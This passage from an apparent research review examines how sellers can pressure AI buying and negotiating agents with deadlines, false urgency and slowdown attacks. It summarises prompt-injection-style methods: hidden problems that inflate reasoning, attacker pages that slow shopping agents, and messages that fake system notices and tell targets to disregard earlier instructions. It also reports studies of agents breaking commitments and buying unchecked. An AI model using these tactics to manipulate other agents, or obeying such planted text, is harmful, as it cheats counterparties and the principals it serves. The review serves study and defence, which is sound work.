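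In another study, the time pressure came from the agents' own instructions. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents and gave 20 of them targets of three sales within five days and two purchases within three days. Across five models, these agents committed to 1,921 deals, compared with 1,457 under ordinary instructions. Attempts to promise the same item to more than one buyer rose from 71 to 107, although nobody had told the agents to break rules.

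In 19% of the hurried agents' completed purchases, compared with 14% without the deadlines, the seller had overstated the item's condition, did not own it or had promised it to someone else. In most of these cases, the seller had promised the item twice. Some of the sellers were under the same pressure, so the increase doesn't show that the buyers had become less careful. The study does suggest that a deadline can make agents take on commitments they can't keep, as well as answer late.

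Studies in which fast models compete with slow ones have mostly left out expiring offers. In *Four Bridges* (2026), models played a game without fixed turns, moving between rooms when only some players knew which room was deadly. The fastest model typically responded in 2.4 seconds and took 13 turns per game, while the slowest needed 8.7 seconds and took four. More turns did not clearly bring better results. When they didn't know which room was deadly, the fastest model ended up in it 33% of the time and the slowest 39%, but the second fastest only 25%.

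Speed helped more clearly in *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Giving up some answer quality for faster responses raised a model's win rate in the video game Street Fighter by up to 80% and its daily return in a trading test by up to 26.5%. In both tasks, acting sooner is an advantage in itself. With an expiring offer, an agent gets the same benefit from answering one second after the offer arrives as from answering one second before the deadline, so a faster agent gains only if it uses the time it saves to check the offer.

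A short deadline can also weaken an agent before any negotiation starts, by leading its developers to choose a faster but less capable model. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes a bargaining game in which an AI model helped people during 60-second turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better in simulations but took more than 40 seconds to respond, so the study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still took more than ten seconds of each turn. A company whose suppliers set short deadlines might make the same choice for its purchasing agent.

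A direct test would need goods that an agent can check, a check that takes a known time, and a seller that sometimes leaves its offer open and sometimes lets it expire before the check can finish. Researchers could then count how often the buyer accepts without checking, refuses, or runs out of time. The share of offers accepted without checking is the *q* of the machine-part example, which determines whether the deadline is profitable for the seller. The tactic would be unprofitable against a slow model that usually misses the deadline, but could be profitable against a fast one that responds to "act with urgency" by agreeing.

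## Making the other agent's decision slower

An exploding offer hurts a buyer when it expires before the buyer's agent can finish checking it. A seller can cause this without shortening the deadline by making the check take longer or require more computation. It might show the agent text that triggers needless reasoning, make facts about its goods hard to look up, or add terms that require the agent to consult its principal.

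### Text that sets off needless reasoning

Many programs take longer on some inputs than others. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), this was already true of translation software, but running times vary far more for reasoning models.

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) showed that an outsider can exploit this without changing the user's request. They hid unrelated problems in documents that a model had to read to answer a question. The model worked through the hidden problems and then, in most cases, answered the user's question about as well as before. The table shows their results for OpenAI's o1.

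| Task | Reasoning tokens, normally | Reasoning tokens, with a hidden problem | Increase | Accuracy, normally | Accuracy, with a hidden problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about long web pages | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 91% | 95% |
| Questions about short passages | 160 | 7,440 | 46× | 100% | 100% |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× | 74% | 72% |
| Locating objects in a story | 720 | 7,320 | 10× | 34% | 30% |
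| Assigning people to a team | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× | 56% | 64% |

The 46-fold increase is so large mainly because the short passages normally needed little reasoning. The hidden problem added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens in every row. For an agent facing a deadline, this added amount matters more than the ratio, because at 100 tokens a second it would delay the agent by more than a minute, whether the original task took two seconds or thirteen.

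The effect varied across the nine models tested. DeepSeek-R1 wrote at most 330 extra tokens on the three story tasks. Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, and the largest fall was 14 percentage points, for Claude 3.7 on the murder mysteries.

A 2026 revision of the study added coding agents. Hiding a problem in an instruction file made OpenCode use 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens, Codex 4.3 times as many and Claude Code 2.8 times as many. All their programs still passed their tests. Newer models were no more resistant. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

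*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay in seconds on an agent that searched an imitation online shop for a product matching its instructions. With Llama 3.1 70B, a task that normally took 30 seconds took 325 after the agent had read the attackers' text. With GPT-OSS-120B, the time rose from 28 seconds to 310. Both agents still made the right purchase about 96% of the time, so a principal who looked only at the purchases would have noticed nothing wrong.

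These times apply only once the agent has opened a page that the attacker controls. Li and colleagues got the shopping agent to do this in about 95% of attempts with full access to the model's internals, but in only 55% to 58% through a provider's interface. The second test used two old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. A seller might find it easier to get its page opened, because the buyer's agent visits its pages anyway. However, Li and colleagues note that agents often shorten or summarise cluttered shop pages, which could remove a long passage before the model reads it.

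Text in a picture can also slow a model down. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, placed signs in road scenes and timed models that had to choose a driving action. The most effective wording made one model take almost seven times as long, and printed signs in front of a real camera caused slowdowns of up to 4.7 times. Most text had no such effect. Shopping agents that work from screenshots also read text in images, but the experiment didn't test them.

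### Why filters struggle

Kumar and colleagues tried three products that screen text for attacks on language models, and none of them flagged the hidden problems. This is understandable, since the text contains nothing forbidden.

They then had a second model remove irrelevant material from the document before the first model read it. When the hidden problem was tailored to the document, filtering eliminated the extra reasoning but roughly halved accuracy, apparently because it also removed useful facts. When the problem was general-purpose, filtering left most of the extra reasoning in place and the model got every question wrong. Rewording the documents worked better. It stopped the general-purpose attack completely and cut reasoning under the tailored attack to 1.5 times the normal amount, but accuracy was 50% and 40% respectively, compared with 60% without an attack.

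In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-sounding questions that cause very long reasoning. These questions produced six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary ones, and 98.4% of them got past a detector that examined both the question and the response. But when Kumar and colleagues put such questions in a document instead of sending them directly, o1's reasoning grew by less than a fifth. Neither study tested a message from a seller, which falls somewhere between a direct question and a document because the agent has to answer it but takes its instructions from someone else.

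A hidden puzzle on a product page would also be awkward for a seller to explain if anyone found it, while an overlong contract looks like ordinary business.

### Goods that are expensive to inspect

The seller can also make the facts harder to get, without interfering with the agent's reasoning. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, describes a test of this by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, who revised their paper in October 2026. They built a simulated shop called Tool-Lab that shows a model each product detail only on request, so they could record what each model looked up before it chose.

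In one experiment, Wadi and Ma had eight language models choose between packages of coffee. Finding the best value required both the price and the weight. For example, 250 grams for $8.99 is $3.60 per 100 grams, while 400 grams for $12.49 is $3.12, so a model that looked only at the price would pick the worse deal. They varied whether each lookup was free or carried a simulated cost of $10, and whether the instructions asked for the lowest price per weight or described the goal more vaguely. The table shows how often the models chose the lowest unit price, averaged across all eight.

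| Instructions | Free lookups | $10 per lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the instructions were vague and lookups were costly, the models often failed to ask for the weight. They also skipped the cents, which the shop listed separately from the dollars. No real shop does that, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in a single field. Models could still fail to ask for the weight.

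The models may not have been wrong to stop checking, since paying $10 to save 48 cents per 100 grams on a bag of coffee is a bad bargain. The experiment shows that raising the cost of inspection changes what agents look at, which is what a seller would need, but it doesn't show that agents give up too early. The precise instruction kept most models looking even when it wasn't worth the money. It therefore protects a buyer from a seller that hides the facts, but could also lead the agent to overspend on checking.

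Few sellers could charge $10 for a look at the label, but a seller can slow an agent down by putting the weight in an image, spreading the fees over several pages or running a slow website. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well merchants' sites work for shopping agents, gives the example of a page where the only tax information is that tax is added at checkout. An agent with a fixed budget can't tell from that page whether it can afford the item.

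One remedy is to give the agent the total payment for each offer. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI buyers received correct total payments alongside the original terms of competing subscriptions. However, the experiment did not account for the effort of verifying those totals, which a seller can increase.

Sellers can also push an agent towards checks it doesn't need. In an example from *Loyal Agents* (2026), an agent was deciding whether to buy renters' insurance that already met all four of its principal's requirements. Three misleading items, including a scare story and an invented limited discount, pushed it towards asking the insurer for more verification first. The agent ignored them and bought the policy. Because the example illustrates a success, it is little evidence of how often agents resist. Still, clear requirements seem to have helped here,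 as they did in Tool-Lab.

### Terms that need a person's approval

*Paying to Know* (2026), a proposal for markets in product information, suggests that an agent should stop gathering facts when the next one is worth less than its price or the trouble of interrupting a human. A seller can influence how often the agent has to interrupt one. The Universal Commerce Protocol lets a seller send an order back for the buyer's review. A seller could also prompt an interruption by adding an unusual clause, or an accessory that takes the total above the agent's spending limit.

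The request then has to wait for the principal's attention. If the principal looks at messages once an hour, the chance of seeing a request within a 30-minute window is 50%. Other requests may also be waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that share one person's limited attention. In its procurement test, each agent has to choose from four suppliers the cheapest one that can deliver in time, but the person never said how soon the goods were needed. The agent can ask the person or search a packet of documents, most of them misleading. The researchers chose how available the person was instead of measuring it, so the test doesn't show how long approvals take in real companies.

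The procurement test also includes work that the agent can do without the missing answer, such as finding each supplier's current quote and calculating the full cost of delivery. An agent that does this while it waits can't shorten the wait, but it needs less time once the answer arrives.

A seller that wants an unchecked sale often has little reason to trigger this wait. If the agent can't buy without approval, an offer that expires before approval arrives earns the seller nothing. The seller would benefit only if the principal, seeing two minutes left, approved the purchase without reading it. More often, the seller would gain by avoiding the approval step, for example by splitting a $900 order into two of $450 when the agent can place orders of up to $500 without approval. A rival buyer for the same goods has more to gain from the delay.

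### When a slower check meets a deadline

If a check normally takes 10 seconds, an offer that lasts 30 seconds leaves plenty of time. If the seller makes the check five times slower, it takes 50 seconds and the offer expires first. The 30-second deadline now works as an exploding offer, though the seller never shortened it. This is an inference from separate findings, because the slowdown experiments did not include an offer that could expire.

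The machine-part example shows how the two tactics combine. As before, 70% of parts are good, delay costs the buyer 5 cents a second, and the buyer can run a 60-second full check, a 20-second short check or no check. Suppose the seller can slow both checks equally, and the buyer knows by how much.

| Slowdown | Full check takes | Short check takes | Best plan, no deadline | Buyer expects | Best plan, 90-second deadline | Buyer expects |
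|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 s | 20 s | Full check | $11 | Full check | $11 |
| 2× | 120 s | 40 s | Full check | $8 | Short check | $6 |
| 4× | 240 s | 80 s | Short check | $4 | Short check | $4 |
| 5× | 300 s | 100 s | Short check | $3 | Accept unchecked | $2 |
| 7× | 420 s | 140 s | Accept unchecked | $2 | Accept unchecked | $2 |

A large enough slowdown therefore works even without a deadline, because the buyer decides that checking isn't worth the wait. If the seller adds a deadline, a smaller slowdown has the same effect.

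Slowing the buyer's agent can hurt the seller if the buyer doesn't know about the slowdown. An agent that expects to finish in 60 seconds will start the full check. If the slowdown doubles that to 120 seconds, the agent will still be working when the offer expires at 90. The buyer has then wasted $4.50 and the seller has lost the sale. A hidden slowdown helps the seller only if the agent accepts the offer without finishing the check when time runs short. It suits a competitor better, since a rival buyer or seller gains whenever the agent misses the deadline.

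### What a cap on reasoning can do

One defense is to limit how long the agent may reason, but lowering its reasoning effort isn't enough because that setting doesn't fix a maximum. In Kumar and colleagues' test, o1 normally wrote about 350 reasoning tokens at low effort. A hidden problem raised this to 4,940, about six times what o1 wrote at high effort without an attack.

A hard cap on response length limits the delay, but a provider's general cap may be far too high for a short offer. Liu and colleagues simulated a service that cut off every response at about 32,000 tokens. At 100 tokens a second, a response of that length takes more than five minutes. Attackers sent only 10% of the requests but used 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the service could handle. The simulation also shows that an attack on an agent's provider could slow the agent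 down even if the attack had nothing to do with the purchase.

Li and colleagues argue that no fixed limit works well. A tight limit interrupts honest but difficult tasks, while a loose one leaves room for a slower attack that stays below it. They did not measure this trade-off, but the machine part example can illustrate its size. Suppose the buyer caps its full check at 90 seconds and accepts the offer if the check hasn't finished by then. One part in ten is complicated and needs a 150-second check. Without the cap, the buyer expects to gain $6.50 from such a part. With the cap, it spends $4.50 on an unfinished check and expects $2 from the purchase, for an expected loss of $2.50. The cap costs the buyer $9 on each complicated part, or an average of 90 cents across all parts.

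If the buyer doesn't notice the attack, the cap limits the loss on an ordinary part to the same $2.50. Without the cap, an elevenfold slowdown, about what Li and colleagues measured, would cost the buyer $19. But if the check takes only five times as long as normal, the cap increases the loss, because letting the check finish would cost only $1.

The cap saves time, but the buyer still doesn't get the result of the check. In the slowdown studies, most of the correct answers came from models that were free to finish both the hidden problem and their real task. A model that has to stop partway may have used its whole allowance on the hidden problem. In the real-time games described earlier, a reasoning model that had to stop at a fixed limit did far worse than one that didn't reason at all.

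Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the limit from information the agent can trust, such as the user's question, so that a hostile document can't raise it. They did not test this. A buyer's software could base the limit on the price and the principal's instructions and ignore the seller's page, but then a long, honest contract would get no more time than a short one.

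## False claims of urgency

A seller can also pressure a buyer's agent by telling it to hurry while leaving the offer open. An agent that believes this false claim of urgency acts as if it faced a real deadline. Short deadlines and slowed checks, by contrast, work because the agent actually runs out of time.

Suppose the seller of the machine part says its offer ends in 10 seconds, but would still sell an hour later. When 70% of parts are good, accepting unchecked gains the buyer $2 on average. A free 60-second check gains it $14 on average if the claim is false and nothing if the claim is true. The buyer should therefore check unless it is more than about 86% sure that the claim is true. When only 60% of parts are good, accepting unchecked loses money on average, so the buyer should check no matter how sure it is that the claim is true.

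A false deadline is also less risky for the seller than a real one. When 60% of parts were good, a real deadline paid off only if more than 60% of buyers accepted without checking, because the seller lost everyone else. Buyers who ignore a false deadline check the part and buy it if it is good, as they would have done anyway. Each buyer the seller fools earns it an extra $12, and each one who believes the claim and walks away costs it $18, so the seller gains if it fools more than three buyers for every two it scares off.

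### Attacks tuned for profit

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find how much one agent could take from another. The attacker ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each of five rounds, the search wrote variations on the attacker's instructions, tried them against the same target, and kept the four that earned the most. Nobody told the search which tactics to use or labelled any message as manipulative.

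In the main game, two agents had up to ten turns to agree on how to split 100 points. Each had costs of 30, so an agent that received 50 points gained 20. If they failed to agree, both got zero. The two agents' costs total 60, so every agreement leaves a combined surplus of 40. If the attacker's surplus is above 40, the target's is negative, and the target would have done better to refuse.

The table shows the average surplus over 20 games.

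| Target model | Attacker, before the search | Attacker, after the search | Target, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

Before the search, the attacker got about half of the 40 points. Afterwards, it averaged more than 40 against five of the six models. GPT-OSS-120B ended up with 5 of the 100 points, far too few to cover its costs.

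GPT-5.2 averaged −13.1, although it looks safer if judged only by the attacker's average against it, which was slightly less than 40. The two averages add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies that about seven of the 20 games ended without a deal. GPT-5.2 refused more often than the other models did, but the deals it accepted were usually very bad for it, and it lost about 20 points on average in the other 13 games.

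The other games gave similar results. In one, the attacker rented a computer chip from GPT-OSS-120B. The rental was worth $80 to the attacker and cost GPT-OSS-120B $40, but GPT-OSS-120B accepted an average of $20 or less. In another, the two agents could fund a shared project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each of them, and GPT-OSS-120B paid the whole cost.

Many of the messages that the search settled on used urgency. In some, the attacker presented a lopsided split as a default that would apply automatically unless the target accepted at once. In others, it warned that the system would record only the first payment, or that long negotiations would lower the target's score. An attacker posing as an ordinary customer said it had a cheaper offer elsewhere that would soon expire. The only real time limit was ten turns, and running out of them would have left the target with zero, which was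 better than what it accepted.

Wang and colleagues stress that the attacker relied mainly on negotiating tactics such as urgency and plausible constraints, and less on the planted instructions that security tests usually look for. But several of their examples order the target to disregard its earlier instructions, and many imitate notices from the software running the game. In the hiring negotiations described earlier, a note to act with urgency worked when it came from the real software. An attacker that successfully imitates the software may be effective because the target gives its messages the same authority.

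Some of the tactics had nothing to do with time. In one, the attacker made a terrible split look generous by claiming that the display had swapped the two agents' shares. Other messages were ordinary haggling, including proposals for an even split. The study did not measure how much each tactic earned, so the figures in the table do not isolate the effect of urgency. The figures are also for targets with no special protection. Short written warnings based on the worst games greatly reduced the losses.

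### Invented rules and emergencies

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a Microsoft Research study by Huang, Payne and colleagues, seems at first to contradict these results. It found that familiar pressure, such as telling a seller to take it or leave it, often failed. The agents were much more likely to accept the same low price when the buyer gave an absurd reason for it.

In one simulated market, a seller had ten coffee beans that it valued at $4 each, and a buyer with $30 valued them at $8 each. They had five turns to agree. Any price between $4 and $8 per bean benefited both, while a seller that accepted less than $4 would have been better off not selling. When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds without special instructions, every outcome fell within that range.

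The researchers then gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many of which had nothing to do with trade, and asked it to turn each one into about a dozen bargaining strategies, for a total of about 30,000. The strategies included citing a fictitious treaty that capped the price of coffee, warning of a climate emergency that was about to make the beans worthless, and claiming that a payment system was mathematically unable to pay more. Another was to describe each passing round as a rising tide that would soon drown the seller and its stock.

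When a GPT-5 buyer used these strategies, Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%. These rates count only deals that were worse for the seller than no deal, so they would not include a seller that the buyer talked down from $6 to $4.10.

Huang and colleagues suspect that models resist the familiar tactics because they have seen them often in training. Developers train models on human writing and human judgements of danger, then test them with attacks that people can think of. Few people would fall for a coffee treaty, so few would think to warn a model about one. A model trained to be helpful may then engage with the story instead of dismissing it. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. It also gives no loss rate for plain ultimatums, so we can't tell how much the absurd reasons added.

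### Why the same models resist one attack and accept another

The two studies differ partly because Huang and colleagues averaged over a large pool of strategies, most of which failed, while Wang and colleagues reported the results of the best instructions their search found for each target.

The average success rate across strategies can be low even when one of them is very effective. Suppose one strategy in 200 always works on a particular model and the rest never do. A buyer that picks strategies at random succeeds 0.5% of the time, while one that finds the working strategy and keeps using it succeeds every time. Real success rates are unlikely to be this extreme, but an attacker can repeat whatever worked last time, especially when thousands of agents run on the same commercial model.

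If one in 200 strategies works, 60 random attempts have only a 26% chance of including it. Wang and colleagues' search needed no more than about 60 sets of instructions per target because it also used partial successes. If a message got the target to accept 40 points instead of 50, the search kept that message and built on it.

Research on emotional pressure also suggests that adapting to the other side helps. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate over 20 new and used items and told the buyer which emotion to feel at each turn. They used an evolutionary search to look for the sequences of emotions that saved the buyer the most money in the fewest rounds. Buyers using those sequences did better than buyers that kept one emotion throughout or had no emotional instructions. The study did not test urgency.

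The content of the message matters as well. A seller told to take it or leave it should still refuse a price below its cost, because the ultimatum doesn't change what the seller gets by leaving. A false rule, however, changes what the seller thinks will happen if it refuses.

Suppose the attacker in the points game proposes to keep 90 points and give the target 10. The target ends up with −20 points if it accepts and zero if it refuses. The attacker then claims that this split will apply automatically unless the target accepts at once, and that a late answer carries a further penalty of 20 points. If that were true, the target would lose 40 points by refusing, so accepting would be better. A target that thinks the claim is more likely true than false should accept, because it expects to lose more than 20 points by refusing.

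Without the penalty, accepting would never be strictly better under the false default, because the target would get −20 either way if the claim were true and could avoid the loss if it were false. The threat of something worse makes hurrying look rational. A target that falls for it may have done the arithmetic correctly and erred only in believing a stranger's account of the rules. More time to reason would not help much unless the agent used it to check the rules against a source the attacker did not control.

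This account fits both studies, but neither proves it. Huang and colleagues found that models resisted appeals to authority, while many of Wang and colleagues' attacks used messages falsely attributed to an authority. Adaptation might explain why those attacks worked, or models may respond differently to a supposed message from their own system than to a negotiator's claim to be an expert. The models and games also differed. A clearer test would keep the price the same and give the same target an urgent demand, a false rule, both, and neither.

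### Countdown timers and limited stock

Online shops often use designs that push customers into choices they did not intend to make. Researchers call these *dark patterns* and usually group countdown timers with low-stock notices, since both suggest that the chance to buy will soon disappear.

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested such designs on web-browsing agents in *DECEPTICON*. They built 600 tasks, 80 of them using urgency, on imitation websites and ran each task with and without the deceptive element. Without it, no agent made the unwanted choice. The table shows how often the designs worked.

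| Who did the task | Urgency designs | All deceptive designs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenAI o3, low effort | 50.0% | 59.6% |
| People | 22.7% | 31.0% |

All six agents were at least twice as likely as people to give in to claims of urgency. The gap may be smaller on real websites, because the researchers' software had used an AI agent's attempts at the tasks to make the designs harder to avoid. The researchers also copied 100 tasks from real websites, but only four of these involved urgency.

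The study also reports that reasoning for longer made Gemini 2.5 Flash easier to manipulate. The deceptive designs worked on it 37.6% of the time with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens, and 71.2% of the time with a limit of 16,384. In one task, the agent had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up warned that one air fryer would soon be gone forever. With little reasoning, the agent dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later decided that the message might be a sign of a good product, and bought that air fryer.

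However, the agent also completed more tasks when it reasoned for longer, up from 16.4% to 26.9%. At the lower limit, at least 46% of attempts ended with the agent neither finishing the task nor falling for the design, compared with as little as 2% at the higher limit. If the agent rarely did both in the same attempt, it fell for the design in about 70% of the attempts that ended in either outcome at the lower limit, and about 73% at the higher limit. Much of the increase may therefore have occurred because the agent became capable enough to reach the point where the design could affect it. Extra reasoning gave no protection, but the evidence that it makes agents more gullible is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

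When a second model looked for deceptive elements and warned the agent about them, urgency designs worked less than a fifth as often. Describing such designs in the agent's instructions helped less.

### When scarcity has little effect

Other tests found much weaker effects. In *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort shopped in a mock store that could use eight methods to steer it towards a worse product. It made the best purchase in 59 of 60 attempts when the store used only scarcity and popularity claims, but in only 51.7% of attempts when the store used all eight methods. Methods that controlled which products the agent saw did the most damage, and paid placement alone accounted for most of the loss.

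Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*, tested eight common sales promotions on four models. Scarcity claims had inconsistent effects and sometimes made the agents less likely to choose a product. Only product ratings reliably influenced the agents as they do people.

The newer model in *CAVEAT* may be better at ignoring pressure, but the task probably matters too. An agent told to buy "the best" air fryer has no clear standard, so it can mistake a claim that one is selling out for useful information. It has less reason to rely on that claim if it can compare two products on price and features.

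Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such a claim is worth in money. They showed models two matched products, added one sentence of sales talk to one of them, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six kinds of sales talk each won at least 95% of choices, but the price increases needed to cancel them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A notice of low stock won more often at equal prices than a favourable description of how many buyers kept the product, yet a smaller price increase cancelled it.

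A test with equally priced products can therefore overstate the effect of scarcity claims. Such a claim may determine which of two similar air fryers the agent buys without persuading it to pay much more for either. It can still do harm in the machine-part example, where the price stays the same and the loss comes from skipping the check.

### Buying without enough information

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) ran the closest test of that kind of mistake in *Preference Is Not Permission*. They gave 16 models a shopper's history, a product and an instruction to buy on the shopper's behalf. The shopper always had a particular concern, such as whether shoes would fit. They then changed the price, return policy, stock level or information about that concern, usually one at a time.

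When instructed to buy only if they were certain, no models bought a product that lacked the necessary information, even if stock was low. When instructed just to buy the best match, they bought such products 42% of the time if stock was low. The low-stock notice added 12 percentage points on average, and 40 for the model it affected most. Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 models almost always declined to buy, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B bought every time.

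The researchers also asked 15 people how far they would let an agent go in each case. When information was missing, low stock made the models less cautious but made people more cautious, perhaps because they recognised it as a sales tactic.

In 60% of the purchases where the information was missing or contradictory, the model had reported the problem in the same response. To avoid those purchases, the model needed a rule about what to do after finding a problem, rather than a better ability to spot missing information.

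Even a modest effect could be worthwhile for a seller, since a low-stock notice costs nothing to display. Suppose the notice leads 12 in every 100 buyers of the machine part to accept unchecked instead of checking first, and scares nobody off. With 60% good parts, the seller earns an extra $12 from each of those 12, or $144 on top of the $1,800 it would have earned from 100 open offers.

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a more blatant trap, an obviously fake deal that nine models bought in 37% of 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it. This is strong evidence that many agents buy things they should question, but an overall rate can't separate the effect of urgency from that of a low price. Separating them would require testing the same deal with and without each.

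Shimizu and colleagues' results suggest that a fake deal may not need urgency. They showed the models a product at an ordinary price, in stock, from a new seller with no ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought it and the Gemini 2.5 models bought it about a quarter of the time, but the models most inclined to buy did so in at least 93% of cases. A seller doesn't need to invent a deadline to keep agents like these from checking, because they would not have checked anyway.

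## What faster and stronger agents gain

An agent that buys without checking rewards whichever seller reaches it first, even if no offer expires. A seller can also gain by running a stronger model that bargains better. Speed and bargaining skill are easy to confuse because money can buy either, but a model that reasons for longer usually answers later. Most experiments have measured only one of the two.

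### Replying first

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study trade between agents. Some agents act for customers who want a Mexican meal or a contractor, and others act for the businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller has 33 customers and 99 businesses.

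Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or live music. Getting everything is worth twice the average price of the items, and getting only part is worth nothing. If the average price is $10 and an agent pays that much, its customer gains $10 if the business provides everything and loses $10 if it doesn't. Buying without checking makes sense only if the chance that the business provides everything is more than one half.

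The researchers first listed three identical businesses in different positions in the search results, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. They then tested the order in which proposals arrived, and every model strongly favoured the first. The first proposal won between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third hardly ever won. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time.

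Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4.1 when it hired contractors: it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Those percentages would fit 9 and 2 purchases out of 15, so the ratio may depend on very few cases. Ratios also become unstable when models almost never accept the third proposal. The finding that every model accepted the first proposal most of the time is more reliable than any of the ratios.

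The paper describes no deadlines or expiring offers in this market. The agents could have waited for the other proposals but rushed anyway. A seller doesn't need an exploding offer against such a buyer, because the buyer already treats every offer as if it were about to expire.

The test shows that agents don't wait, but doesn't measure how much they lose by not waiting. If three proposals are equally good, a buyer loses nothing by taking the first. If each instead gives the buyer a surplus anywhere from $0 to $18, as in the earlier search example, the first is worth $9 on average and the best of three $13.50, so a buyer that could have waited for free loses an average of $4.50.

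The bias makes speed valuable to sellers. Suppose three sellers offer the machine part at $80 and make $30 on each sale. At GPT-4.1's rates, a seller that moves from third place to first raises its expected profit from $4 to $18. If it stays third and cuts its price, it gains little, because the buyer has usually paid before the cheaper offer arrives. But if all three sellers pay for faster systems, one of them still comes third, much as in the speed races of financial markets.

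First-proposal bias may also explain why customers did worse when their agents had more choice. When the researchers returned 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads an agent to contact more unsuitable businesses, one of which may then reply first. They did not test this explanation, but it fits another of their results. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome when given only the three best matches, where taking the first proposal would do little harm.

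### Do newer models still rush?

All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have repeated the reply-order test on 2026 models. The closest later work tests the order of options in a list. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels in 3,600 tasks and showed each task in both orders. Five models, all with eight billion parameters or fewer, picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, generally responded to what the hotels offered, though some only weakly.

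Ignoring list order is only limited evidence that an agent will wait for better offers. The stronger models in Microsoft's market also ignored list order, but they still took the first proposal to arrive. A list shows all the options at once, so the agent never has to decide whether to wait. List order also remains a problem for some agents. Buecheler and colleagues found a strong bias toward options that came first and had to correct for it when they measured the effect of sales talk.

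Newer models seem to differ in how long they will wait for a better price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents could either accept the best price on offer or hold out. Agents using a large Gemini model typically traded once the gap between the best bid and the best asking price had narrowed to about 50 cents, while those using a large GPT model mostly waited until the gap had almost disappeared. The GPT agents gave up less profit on each trade, but risked losing the trade to another agent or having the round end before they traded.

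A fast agent may get to make the opening offer more often, which is a different advantage from replying sooner. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), agents haggling over a camera generally settled on a higher price when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and on a lower one when the buyer opened. But Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found almost no effect in supply-contract negotiations, where buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when they didn't. Their agents knew the formulas for both sides' profits, so they may have learned less from an opening number than they would in ordinary haggling.

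### Bargaining better

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested the effect of a model's strength separately from its speed. They collected 100 real products, from electronics to houses, and had nine models bargain over a sample of 50. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The agents had up to 30 rounds and no time limit, so slower models were not at a disadvantage.

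To see how much an owner loses by using a weaker model, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared the pairings on 39 negotiations that all of them had completed.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Payment, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6.1% | – |
| Weaker | Strong | 3.0% to 5.1% | About 1% to 2% higher |
| Strong | Weaker | 11.3% to 17.4% | About 7% to 14% lower |

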